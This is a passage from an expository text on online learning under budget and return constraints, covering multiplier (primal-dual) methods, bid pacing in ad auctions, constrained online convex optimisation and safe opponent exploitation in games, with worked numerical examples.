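
Immorlica and colleagues also found an algorithm whose ratio is of order log T when there is only one budget. It starts by guessing at random how much the best fixed policy earns per unit of budget. Slivkins explains that the ratio is constant when the guess is close. About log T guesses, each double the one before, cover the whole range, so a random guess is close with probability about 1 in log T.

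### The choice of benchmark

The benchmark for all these ratios is the best fixed policy, known in the knapsack literature as the best fixed distribution over actions. Immorlica and colleagues considered and rejected two alternatives.

A policy that may change its action from round to round is too strong a benchmark. Suppose the horizon T is 10,000 rounds, split into 1,000 phases of 10, and the budget B is 10. Buying earns 1 per round in one phase and nothing in the others. The best policy in hindsight buys only in the rewarding phase and earns 10. An agent that learns an item's value only by buying it must spend 1 unit to test a phase, so it can test at most 10 of the 1,000. If each phase is equally likely to be the rewarding one, the agent earns less than 0.1 on average. In general, the ratio against this benchmark is at least T/B² when B is at most √T.

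The best single action is too weak a benchmark. In the two-halves example, always buying earns T/4 in either case, but buying on a coin toss in every round earns 3T/8 when the late items are valuable. Also, in the worst case, no algorithm guarantees a much larger fraction of this benchmark than picking an action at random at the start and keeping it.

### The multiplier method

The schedule of 80 per cent early and 20 per cent late requires the agent to know which two cases are possible. The multiplier method, also called the primal-dual method, needs only the horizon and the budget. It puts a price λ on each unit of spending and adjusts the price as the agent goes along. For an agent that sees the current offers before choosing, it works as follows:

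1. Set λ to 0 and choose a small step size η.
2. In each round, take the action with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. The void action scores 0, so the agent declines any offer that scores less.
3. If the action cost c, change the price to λ + η(c − b), but keep it between 0 and 1/b. The price rises after spending above b and falls after spending below it.
4. Once less than 1 unit of money remains, take only the void action.

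The table shows six rounds for an agent with b = 0.5. The step size of 0.5 is much larger than it would be in practice so that the changes are easy to see.

| Round | Value | Cost | Price before | Value minus priced cost | Decision | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | buy | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | buy | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | decline | 0.25 |
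| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | buy | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | buy | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | buy | 0.7 |

The agent declines the offer in round 3 but accepts an identical one in round 4 because the price has fallen in between. In round 5 it buys an item worth only 0.3 because the item is cheap. The item's cost is below b, so the price still falls.

After six rounds the agent has spent 4.4 units, which is 1.4 more than the 3 units that b allows for six rounds. The price is exactly η times this excess, 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. If every item costs 1 and is worth at most 1, the agent stops buying when the price reaches 1, so it can get at most about 1/η units ahead of its budget. With T = 10,000 and a step size η of 0.01, that is 100 units out of a budget of 5,000. A smaller step size would let the agent get further ahead, and a larger one would make the price fluctuate more, so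 the usual step size is of order 1/√T.

The price only keeps spending roughly on schedule. The stopping rule in step 4 keeps every run within the budget, and a software cap on a language-model agent works the same way.

The price is capped at 1/b because it never needs to be higher. An agent that runs out of money after τ rounds has spent b(T − τ) more than its schedule allowed. At a price of 1/b, this excess costs T − τ, which is the most the agent could have earned in the T − τ rounds it misses. The argument relies on the known feasibility margin of b. A return target does not provide a known margin, and the method can fail under such a target.

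An agent that sees rewards and costs only after acting can't carry out step 2 directly. In *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2022) instead use a learning algorithm with sublinear regret to choose the actions. Its payoff is the reward minus the priced cost. For bandit feedback they use EXP3.P, a relative of Hedge. A second learning algorithm sets the price. This task is easier because the agent can work out how every other price would have scored once it knows what it spent.

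Immorlica and colleagues, who designed an earlier version, describe the two algorithms as opponents in a zero-sum game. One chooses actions to raise r + λ(b − c), where r is the reward, and the other sets prices to lower it. In a random environment, the value of this game is the highest average reward per round that any policy can earn while spending an average of b per round, and the agent's average behaviour approaches such a policy.

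### What the multiplier method earns

*Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) proves that, with high probability, the method earns at least as much, up to a sublinear term, as any fixed random policy whose expected cost is at most b in every round. The paper derives the guarantees for both random and adversarial environments from this result.

In a random environment, every round has the same expected costs, so a policy that keeps to the budget on average also keeps to it in each round. The best policy is therefore among those the method can match. Celli and colleagues show that the regret is at most of order (1/b)·√(KT), up to logarithmic factors, even against a policy that knows the distribution and may change its action at any time. With two actions, b = 0.5 and a million rounds, this is about 2,800, or 0.3 per cent of the number of rounds, ignoring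 constants and logarithms.

When an adversary chooses the rewards and costs, the best fixed policy may spend far more than b in some rounds, and the comparison no longer covers it. Fikioris and Tardos instead compare the method with a policy that plays the action that would have earned the most without a budget limit with probability b, and the void action otherwise. No action costs more than 1, so this policy's expected cost never exceeds b in any round. It earns a fraction b of what that action would have earned if played every round, which is at least a fraction b of what the best fixed policy earned. The competitive ratio is therefore at most 1/b, apart from the sublinear term. If costs are not scaled to a maximum of 1, this bound is the highest possible cost divided by the per-round budget, which is 2 for the purchasing agent that pays up to 2 units per item and has 1 unit per round.

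The method reaches this limit in the two-halves example. The early items are worth 0.5 and cost 1, so the agent buys when the price is below 0.5 and declines when it is above. The price settles near 0.5 and the agent buys in about half of the early rounds, which uses half of its budget by half-time. If the late items are worthless, the agent earns T/8 and the best fixed policy earns T/4, a ratio of 2, which equals 1/b. If they are worth 1, the agent earns about 3T/8, a ratio of 1. When the late items are worthless, the method does worse than the 80 per cent schedule because it always spreads its spending evenly over time.

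No algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than 1/b for every sequence when b is a constant. Fikioris and Tardos proved this with a construction that, for b = 1/4, amounts to four sellers who each trade in one quarter of the rounds. Every item costs 1, and each seller's items are worth 100 times as much as the previous seller's. After any quarter, all the remaining items may turn out to be worthless. The budget pays for one full quarter. The benchmark, chosen in hindsight, spends the whole budget on the last seller whose items have any value. The agent doesn't know which seller that will be, and in at least one quarter it spends, on average, no more than a quarter of its budget. If the valuable items end there, the agent gets about a quarter of the benchmark's reward, since everything it bought earlier adds at most 1 per cent.

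This result and the bound of order log T apply to budgets of different sizes. The log T construction requires a budget smaller than T by a factor of at least some fixed power of T. If B is a constant share of T, the number of phases, 1/b, stays constant as T grows, and so does the bound. Fikioris and Tardos put the best achievable ratio at the smaller of 1/b and a quantity of order log T. With a million rounds and a budget of 500,000, 1/b is 2. With a budget of 1,000, 1/b is 1,000 but the natural logarithm of T is only about 14, so the guessing algorithm has the better guarantee. The construction with sellers can't push the ratio up to 1,000 here, because it would need 1,000 levels of value, each many times the one before. Only about log T such levels fit between 1/T and 1, and items worth less than 1/T add up to less than 1 unit over the whole run.

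Immorlica and colleagues had to set up their algorithm differently for random and adversarial environments, and they asked whether one algorithm could handle both. Celli and colleagues showed that the multiplier method can if the adversary is oblivious, so the agent does not need to know which kind of environment it faces. Fikioris and Tardos extended the ratio of 1/b to adaptive adversaries, but their benchmark uses the rewards and costs that actually occurred. If sellers raised their prices because the agent bought eagerly, the benchmark is calculated with the raised prices too.

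### Pacing bids in repeated auctions

The method is best known for its use in online advertising, where an advertiser may enter a very large number of auctions on one budget. In *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, Balseiro and Gur (2019) study a version they call adaptive pacing for second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

An advertiser who values an ad slot at v and pays p gains v − p. With a price of λ on each unit of spending, the purchase is worthwhile if v − p − λp is positive, which means

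p < v / (1 + λ)

The advertiser doesn't know p in advance, but it can bid v/(1 + λ). It then wins exactly when the highest competing bid, which is what it would pay, is below its own. Suppose v is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, so the bid is 0.6. Against a competing bid of 0.5, the advertiser wins and gains 0.4, at a priced cost of 0.25. Against a competing bid of 0.7, it rightly loses, because the gain of 0.2 would not cover the priced cost of 0.35. After each auction, λ rises if the payment was above b, which lowers the next bids, and falls if the payment was below b, which raises them.

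Pacing has sublinear regret when the competing bids are random draws from a fixed distribution. According to Fikioris and Tardos, against arbitrary bids it earns a share b of what the best sequence of bids would have earned, and no strategy can guarantee more. The best sequence can use a different bid in every auction, so it is a stronger benchmark than a fixed distribution of bids. An agent can compete with the best sequence only in special cases such as second-price auctions.

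When advertisers all pace their spending at once, the prices each one faces depend on the others' bids, which are neither random draws nor hostile. Balseiro and Gur proved that bids then converge. They also found conditions under which, with many auctions and many competitors, an advertiser gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy, even one with complete information. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) gives a guarantee for the whole market that does not depend on convergence. If all bidders pace, the expected liquid welfare, which is the total value bidders win with each bidder's share capped at its budget, is at least half of the maximum that any allocation of the slots could achieve. The result covers both second-price and first-price auctions.

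In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidding v/(1 + λ) would leave no gain once λ is included in the cost. The right bid depends on how competitors will bid, so the advertiser has to learn what to bid. Celli and colleagues handle this case with the general version of their method, in which a learning algorithm picks a bid for each possible value. This case matters in practice because Google announced in 2019 that its Ad Manager exchange would move to first-price auctions.

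### Following a spending plan

Spending the budget evenly is a poor choice when the agent has some idea of future prices and rewards. Web traffic rises and falls over the day, for example, and platforms such as Meta and Google predict how an advertiser should spread its budget. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that receives such a plan as a list of amounts B₁, …, B_T that add up to B. The agent uses the multiplier method but compares its spending in round t with Bₜ instead of b. It may depart from the plan in any round but must not exceed the total budget.

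The plan makes sublinear regret possible even though rewards and costs may change arbitrarily, because the benchmark must also follow the plan, with an expected cost of at most Bₜ in each round. If the agent sees each offer before choosing, the benchmark may also change its policy from round to round. In the two-halves example, a plan of 0.8 units per round in the first half and 0.2 in the second reproduces the schedule that spends 80 per cent of the budget in the first half. The benchmark earns 0.2T in one case and 0.3T in the other. In both cases, the best fixed policy earns at most 5/4 times as much as an agent that matches the benchmark.

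An agent that sees rewards and costs only after acting can match only a fixed policy that keeps to the plan in every round. With the same plan, such a policy can buy with a probability of at most 0.2, even in the first half, and it earns only 0.05T or 0.15T. An uneven plan can therefore make this agent's benchmark much easier to match and its guarantee correspondingly less valuable.

The regret is of order √T/ρ, up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the smallest amount the plan sets aside for any round. It depends on ρ because the upper limit on the price is now 1/ρ, and a wider range of prices increases the learning algorithms' errors. With 10,000 rounds and ρ = 0.5, the bound is about 200 before constants and logarithms. With ρ = 0.001, it is 100,000, which is more than the agent could earn in total. If the plan sets aside nothing for even one round, the bound is infinite.

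Stradi and colleagues offer two remedies for badly unbalanced plans. If at most about √T rounds have very small amounts, the agent can take the void action in those rounds. It loses at most 1 unit of reward in each, and the usual bound applies to the rest. Otherwise, when ρ is below b/T^(1/4), the agent runs the method as if the smallest amount were b/T^(1/4), which keeps the price from rising too far. The limited price can no longer fully deter overspending, so the agent also cuts every amount in the plan by a fraction 1/T^(1/4) and holds the difference in reserve. The regret is then of order T^(3/4) however unbalanced the plan is. With 10,000 rounds, the agent holds back 10 per cent of the budget, and the bound, before constants and logarithms, is about 1,000, or 10 per cent of the number of rounds. With 100 million rounds, both percentages fall to 1 per cent.

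Because a plan can also be wrong, Stradi and colleagues let the benchmark exceed it by some amount in each round, as long as the benchmark stays within the total budget. The regret bound then grows by the sum of these amounts divided by ρ. If ρ is 0.2 and the benchmark exceeds the plan by 100 units in total, the bound rises by 500 units. The bound is still sublinear if the plan's total error is small compared with T, but not if a forecast misplaces a constant share of the budget. The agent stays within budget even when a bad forecast reduces its reward.

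## Guaranteeing a return on spending

An agent can always stay within a budget by not buying anything more, but that won't raise a return that is below target.

The multiplier method extends to a return target. The shortfall of round t is ω · cₜ − vₜ, which is negative (a surplus) when a purchase does better than the target. The agent puts a second price, μ, on each unit of shortfall and subtracts μ times the shortfall when it scores an action. It raises μ after a shortfall and lowers it after a surplus. The price on spending never needs to exceed 1/b. The corresponding cap for μ is 1/m, where m is the feasibility margin, but the agent doesn't know m. Declining to buy meets the return target with no slack, so any positive margin has to come from profitable purchases.

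A wrong guess in either direction causes problems. With ω = 1, an item that is worth 0.5 and costs 0.9 has a shortfall of 0.4. If the agent caps μ at 1, the item's score is still positive, at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the agent may keep buying such items every round. If the cap is much too high, the scores vary over a wide range, which increases the learning algorithm's errors.

In a random environment, the agent can estimate m from the early rounds, but this doesn't work against an adversary, whose later offers may be unrelated to the early ones. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) added a recovery phase in which the agent offsets its earlier violations. The agent has to know m to decide when to start this phase, because m determines how long the recovery takes.

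### A run that meets the usual requirements and misses the target

Even an agent that knows m can fail. The standard analysis of the multiplier method requires the algorithm that chooses actions and the algorithm that sets prices to each have sublinear regret over the whole run. Castiglioni and colleagues constructed a series of auctions in which both algorithms meet this requirement, yet the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

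Each auction offers three advertising slots. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the middle slot, and so on, and each winner pays its own bid. The slots are worth 1, 1/4 and 1/16 to the advertiser, whose reward is value minus payment. The total reward must be at least the total payment, which means that ω is 2 and the shortfall of a round is twice the payment minus the value. (The published table gives the middle slot a value of 1/2, but the regret calculation uses 1/4, and the example needs 1/4 to work.)

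A bid of 0 always wins the bottom slot for free, which leaves a surplus of 1/16. No other policy guarantees a larger surplus in every round, so m is 1/16 and the price may rise to 16. At first a bid of 1/2 wins the top slot. Later the top slot requires a bid of 1, and a bid of 1/2 wins only the middle one. The three intervals have lengths in proportion 39:12:1, so a run of 5,200 rounds looks like this:

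| Rounds | Bid | Slot won | Reward per round | Shortfall per round | Price μ | Reward minus priced shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 1/2 | top | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1,200 | 0 | bottom | 1/16 | −1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 100 | 1 | top | 0 | 1 | 16 | −16 |

The total shortfall is 0 − 75 + 100 = 25 units, which is T/208. In a million rounds it would be about 4,800 units.

Neither algorithm has any regret. The bids score 1,950 + 75 − 1,600 = 425. Always bidding 0 would also have scored 425, with 325 in rewards and 100 in priced surplus during the last interval. Always bidding 1/2 would have scored the same, gaining 1,950 in the first interval and losing 300 and 1,225 in the other two. The price setter's score, which sums each round's price times that round's shortfall, is 1,600. The best fixed price, 16, would have scored 16 × 25 = 400.

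The bidder has low regret over the whole run despite its terrible final interval because it earlier switched from 1/2 to 0 at exactly the right time, which no fixed bid could have done. Its lead over each fixed bid before the final interval is at least as large as the amount by which it then does worse than that bid. For example, it is 375 units ahead of always bidding 1/2, and in the final interval it loses 1,600 units where that bid would have lost 1,225. The run is a construction, and a particular learning algorithm may never behave this way, but it rules out any proof that relies only on low regret over the whole run. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) gives a similar example with three actions and no auction, so the problem doesn't come from the auction rules.

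### Low regret on every interval

The solution is to require low regret on every interval of consecutive rounds, a property called weak adaptivity. An algorithm with this property can't use an early lead to make up for later mistakes. In the last 100 auctions of the example, always bidding 0 would have scored about 106, while the advertiser scored −1,600. The advertiser's regret on that interval is about a third of T, which is too high for a weakly adaptive algorithm.

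For the price, plain gradient descent is enough:

μ ← max(0, μ + η · shortfall)

Bernasconi and colleagues suggest choosing actions with EXP3-SIX, an algorithm for bandit feedback whose regret on every interval is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

With these two algorithms, the price stays below 2/m without any cap. Castiglioni and colleagues proved this by considering what would have to happen for the price to climb that high. Leaving aside the price on spending, and with rewards and shortfalls of at most 1, the argument is roughly as follows:

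1. The price changes by at most η per round. If it ever reached 2/m, there would be a long stretch in which it climbed from 1/m to 2/m without falling below 1/m.
2. Only shortfalls raise the price. For a climb of this size, the shortfalls times their prices must add up to about 3/(2m²η).
3. A safe policy, which has a surplus of at least m in every round, would have earned a credit of at least m × 1/m = 1 per round. No action earns a reward above 1, so this credit alone matches everything the agent could have earned on the stretch.
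4. The agent's regret on the stretch is therefore at least about 3/(2m²η). But its learning algorithm guarantees a regret of at most order √T times the square of the largest score, and the largest score is of order 1/m. If η is a small enough multiple of 1/√T, the two statements contradict each other.

Both quantities in the last step contain 1/m², so m cancels. The agent can therefore choose η without knowing m.

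A bounded price also bounds the shortfall, because the price is at least η times the total shortfall so far. The total shortfall therefore can't exceed about 2/(mη). With a million rounds, η = 0.001 and m = 0.1, that is 20,000 units, or 0.02 per round. With m = 0.01 it is 0.2 per round, which is a poor guarantee for an agent meant to make a profit. The proof requires a step size somewhat smaller than 1/√T, so the proven bounds are even larger.

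### What the repaired method guarantees

The stopping rule still keeps the agent within its budget in every run. The other guarantees hold with high probability. The violation of the return target is sublinear in both kinds of environment. In a random environment, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best policy that meets both limits in expectation. Against an oblivious adversary, the agent keeps at least a share

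m / (1 + m)

of the benchmark's reward, minus a sublinear term. For m = 0.5 the share is a third, for m = 0.1 it is 9 per cent, and for m = 0.01 it is 1 per cent. The benchmark may even be the best fixed policy that ignores both limits.

The share comes from a mixture of two policies. Suppose that in each round the agent follows the safe policy with probability 1/(1 + m) and the best unconstrained policy otherwise. The safe policy has a slack of at least m, and the other exceeds a limit by at most 1, so the expected excess is at most

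−m · 1/(1 + m) + 1 · m/(1 + m) = 0

The mixture meets the limits in every round and earns at least m/(1 + m) of what the unconstrained policy earns. The agent doesn't know either policy, but its method earns about as much as any policy that meets the limits in every round, including this mixture. A pure budget allows the slightly better share b because a purchase costs at most 1, exceeding the per-round budget by at most 1 − b.

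In many cases the best policy that meets the limits in every round earns much more than the mixture. In the 5,200 auctions above, ignoring the target and always bidding 1/2 earns 1,625, of which the guaranteed 1/17 share is about 96. But an advertiser that bids 1/2 with probability 1/13 and 0 otherwise meets the target in every round and earns 425. The method's guarantee covers that policy too, up to the sublinear term.

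Bernasconi and colleagues proved that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a share larger than m/(1 + m). Their proof uses two scenarios that are identical in the first half, when a risky action earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 1, while a safe action earns nothing and has a slack of m. In the second half of one scenario, the risky action earns nothing but has a slack of 1. In the second half of the other, the risky action keeps earning 1 and exceeding the limit by 1, and the safe action's slack falls almost to zero.

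Let N be the number of risky rounds in the first half. In the scenario where the slack almost disappears, the agent can't make up for an excess later, so it needs

N − m · (T/2 − N) ≤ 0, which means N ≤ m/(1 + m) · T/2

up to a sublinear amount. With m = 0.1 and 1,100 rounds, N is at most 50. If the other scenario then occurs, the agent ends with a reward of 50, while always taking the risky action would have earned 550. That policy even meets the limit over the whole run, because its slack in the second half cancels its excess in the first. As in the bold-and-cautious game, the agent learns too late that it could have taken more risk.

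The same paper extends the repaired method to any number of long-term constraints, with rewards between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1. For a fixed number of actions and constraints, the sublinear term is of order √T/m². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 100,000 when m = 0.1 and the run lasts a million rounds, while 9 per cent of the highest possible reward is about 91,000. On that basis, the bound guarantees nothing until the run is longer than about 1.2 million rounds. The method can also handle a hard budget if the agent starts by saving a sublinear amount to cover any later overspending.

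### When no policy is safe in every round

Against an adversary, a policy has a margin of m only if its expected slack is at least m in every round. A single auction in which all competing bids exceed the advertiser's value reduces m to zero, because the advertiser can only lose the auction, which leaves no slack, or win it at a loss. This problem doesn't arise in a random environment, where the margin depends on averages.

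Castiglioni and colleagues therefore relax the assumption so that a safe policy only has to exist often enough. This can work because the price changes slowly. Suppose one auction in every ten is profitable, and a policy has a surplus of 1 in that auction and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.1. With η = 0.001, the price moves by at most 0.01 over ten auctions, so the occasional surplus earns almost the same credit as a steady surplus of 0.1 would. The agent still has a strong reason to return to the safe policy whenever the price gets high.

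Over a long gap, however, such as 1,000 rounds without a profitable offer, the price can rise by a whole unit before the safe policy earns any credit. If profitable offers stop altogether, no algorithm can remove the shortfall the agent already has.

### Matching only actions that meet the limit in every round

Another approach, from constrained online convex optimisation, needs no margin. The agent aims to match the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round, the benchmark researchers adopted after the 2009 impossibility result. In each round the agent picks a point x, such as a list of probabilities for its possible bids, from a convex set. An adversary then reveals a convex loss function and a convex constraint function, whose value at x should be at most zero.

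Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, gave a simple algorithm for this problem. It works against an adaptive adversary and uses the stricter measure of violation, in which good rounds don't cancel bad ones. The agent keeps the running total of its violations, Q, and proceeds as follows:

1. It observes the round's loss function f and constraint function g, and replaces g by zero wherever g is negative, so that it gets no credit for slack.
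2. It adds the violation at its chosen point to Q.
3. It forms the combined loss f(x) + λe^(λQ) · g(x), with λ = 1/(2√T).
4. It takes one gradient step to reduce the combined loss and, if the step leaves the permitted set, moves to the nearest point of the set.

The factor λe^(λQ) plays the part of the multiplier, but it grows exponentially and never falls. With a million rounds, λ is 0.0005. The factor is 0.0005 when Q is zero, about 0.07 when Q is 10,000, and about 11 when Q is 20,000. So the agent is quite tolerant at first and then becomes strict quickly. (These figures use the algorithm's internal scaling of f and g.)

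The proof compares the agent with a fixed action that has no violations, whose combined loss is therefore just its ordinary loss. Let R be the agent's regret. The guarantee for the gradient steps gives

e^(λQ) − 1 + R ≤ √T + λ√T · e^(λQ)

Since λ√T is 1/2, this simplifies to

R + ½ · e^(λQ) ≤ √T + 1

The exponential term is positive, so R is at most √T + 1. Because R is at least −T/2 in these units, e^(λQ) is at most T plus smaller terms. Taking logarithms shows that Q is at most of order √T · log T.

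The final bounds depend on G, the maximum steepness of the functions, and D, the diameter of the set. If G · D = 1, a single round's violation is at most 1. Over a million rounds, regret is then at most about 2,000 and total violation at most about 61,000, or 0.06 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the violation bound is 0.42 per round. Earlier algorithms that assumed no margin had violations of order T^(3/4), and the best of them had to solve a separate optimisation problem in every round.

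For a return target, this benchmark always exists, because declining meets the target in every round. But it may be weak. If the agent can only buy or decline, and even one round offers a purchase that misses the target, the only fixed policy left in the benchmark is declining, which earns nothing. The algorithm also needs more information than the method of Castiglioni and colleagues, because an advertiser can't take a gradient step on its bidding probabilities without knowing what each possible bid would have yielded.

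The 2024 algorithm needs to know T, and if T is a million, its violation bound is of order √T · log T even after only 100 rounds. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, a later paper, replaces λ with a value that shrinks over the rounds, and scales up the recorded violations so that the exponential never falls. After any number of rounds t, regret is then of order √t, and violation is of order √t up to logarithmic factors. Those factors are large enough that, with G · D = 1, the proven violation bound doesn't fall below the trivial maximum of 1 per round until about four million rounds.

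An agent that cares more about the limit than about reward can accept more regret in exchange for less violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives an algorithm for smooth functions with regret of order √T + T^β and violation of order T^(1−β) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With β = 3/4 and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 33,000 and the violation bound about 32, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

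### When the agent sees its return only through noise

An advertiser knows what it paid for a slot but may have to infer the slot's value from a few sales, so it sees its shortfall only with random errors. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* shows that these errors make the stricter measure of violation unusable.

The argument compares two situations in which the agent picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. In one, the limit is fixed at x ≤ 1/2, but each reading of it is off by +1/2 or −1/2 at random. In the other, the readings are exact, but the limit switches at random between x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1. The agent sees the same data in both. Choosing x gives a regret of 1/2 − x per round if the limit is fixed, and an expected violation of x/2 per round if it switches. The best compromise is x = 1/3, which makes both quantities 1/6. So over T rounds, the larger of regret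 and violation is at least T/6 for any algorithm.

Under a return target, good rounds can usually make up for bad ones, so the paper also studies a more lenient measure, the largest total overspend over any interval of consecutive rounds. For the alternating values −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, the final total is 0, this measure is 1, and the strict measure is T/2. An early surplus can't offset a later loss, because the interval may begin after the surplus. The measure equals the size of the reserve an agent would need to cover its overspending, if the reserve starts full and later savings refill it.

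The paper's algorithm keeps a running balance of the observed overspend, resets it to zero when it turns negative, and weights the constraint by a factor that grows exponentially with the balance. Over T rounds, its expected regret is of order √T and its expected violation, on the lenient measure, is of order √(T log T). For a million rounds, that violation is about 3,700 units before constants. The logarithmic factor cannot be removed without losing the regret bound, because any algorithm that guarantees a violation of order √T under such noise has regret proportional to T in the worst case.

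## Keeping a payoff floor while exploiting an opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can secure a payoff floor from the first round by playing a maximin strategy, but it then earns little from weak opponents. In matching pennies, for example, flipping a fair coin earns 0 on average, even against an opponent who always plays heads. An agent that expects heads can instead play the best response, the strategy that earns the most against the expected behaviour. This wins 1 unit per game if the opponent always plays heads, but loses 1 unit per game if the opponent always plays tails.

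*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) works out the exact trade-off for this game. Suppose the agent plays the best response to its belief with probability λ and otherwise picks its move by a fair coin flip. If the belief is right, the agent earns up to 1 − λ less than it could have. If the belief is as wrong as possible, it earns 1 + λ less. These two shortfalls always add up to 2, and no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other. But in repeated play, the agent can change how much it risks as it learns about its opponent.

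### Strategies that can lose only a stated amount

The exploitability of a strategy is how far below the maximin value the worst opponent can push its expected payoff. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) calls a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the only 0-safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose the agent expects scissors and can accept an expected loss of up to 0.1 per game. Its best strategy is to play rock about 43 per cent of the time, scissors 33 per cent and paper 23 per cent. This averages 0.2 per game if the opponent plays scissors and −0.1 if the opponent plays rock or paper.

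A fixed ε limits the gain against a weak opponent and lets a strong one take ε in every game. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, therefore adjusts ε after each game:

1. Among all ε-safe strategies, the agent plays the one that earns the most according to its model of the opponent.
2. It observes the opponent's move and calculates V, the expected payoff of its own mixed strategy against that move.
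3. It changes ε to ε + f(t + 1) + V − v, where v is the maximin value and f(t + 1) is a small allowance for the next game.

The agent can thus risk more after its model has worked well and less after the model has failed. The allowances are positive, but their average has to shrink to zero. McCracken and Bowling use f(t) = β/t, where β is the gap between v and the lowest payoff in the game.

Before each game, ε equals the total allowances minus the total expected losses so far. The agent's expected loss in the next game can't exceed ε, so its total expected loss never exceeds the sum of the allowances. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1, and the allowances add up to about 7.5 units over 1,000 games and 14.4 over a million. The average loss per game therefore goes to zero, although the total may keep growing slowly.

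McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. In every tournament, each program played 1,000 games against each of the others and against a player that chose its moves at random. The random player, which follows the maximin strategy, came 20th out of 25. They then added Safe Policy Selection to one program at a time and averaged the results over 50 tournaments. Fifteen programs scored significantly more, and none scored significantly less. The weakest program's score rose from −19,674 to 101, while the strongest program's score barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. One mid-ranked program lost 519 units to the strongest without the algorithm and 14 with it.

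Hedge, the randomised algorithm described earlier, can also choose between a program's prediction and the random strategy. Unlike Safe Policy Selection, it is guaranteed to do about as well as the better of the two in the long run. In the tournaments, however, it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs. Safe Policy Selection had two bad pairings, including one in which a program's winnings against the weakest player fell from 803 to 279. Safe Policy Selection limits losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will fully exploit a weak opponent.

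### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Safe Policy Selection gives an agent allowances to risk on experiments, and an opponent can win them. An agent that must earn at least the maximin value on average over a fixed number of games can't take this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that no agent could exploit opponents under this requirement, then disproved it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) identifies when such exploitation is possible.

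Exploiting an opponent while keeping a payoff floor depends on gifts. The opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, which in a two-player zero-sum game are its maximin strategies. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent earns more than the maximin value without risk. It can keep a running balance of these expected gains and later risk up to that amount. It updates the balance as in Safe Policy Selection, but starts at zero and adds no allowances.

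Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the agent's only equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0 in expectation against each of rock, paper and scissors. Even if the opponent always plays scissors, the agent builds up no balance to cover a possible loss, so it can't safely start exploiting the habit.

Now add a fourth move, a fumble, which loses 0.2 units to any of the other three. Neither side has a reason to play it, and the agent's equilibrium strategy stays the same, but that strategy now earns 0.2 whenever the opponent fumbles. Suppose the agent's model always predicts scissors:

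| Game | Balance before | Agent's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | scissors | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | fumble | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 53%, 13%, 33% | scissors | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 80%, 0%, 20% | paper | −0.6 | 0 |

One small mistake by the opponent in game 2 lets the agent start exploiting the opponent's preference for scissors. In game 4 the opponent wins back everything the agent had gained, and the agent returns to its equilibrium strategy with an expected total of 0, the same as if it had never taken a risk.

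The agent must calculate its balance from expected payoffs, not actual winnings. Suppose an agent plays two games of rock-paper-scissors and chooses at random in the first. If it wins, it risks the unit it has won by playing rock in the second game; otherwise it plays at random again. An opponent who knows this plays paper after losing, so the agent wins the first game a third of the time and then always loses the second. Its expected total over the two games is −1/3, because it risked winnings that came from luck.

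In poker, the agent sees only what the opponent did with one hand, not what it would have done with others. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible everywhere else, which gives a cautious estimate of the gift. It plays a best response to its model of the opponent only once the balance covers the whole risk of doing so.

Exact equilibrium strategies are also unknown for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, and programs for it can only approximate an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini replace the maximin value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's approximate strategy. The agent can still keep a balance as before, but the floor is lower. If the approximate strategy can lose 0.05 units per game more than an exact one, so can the agent.

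### Restricted responses

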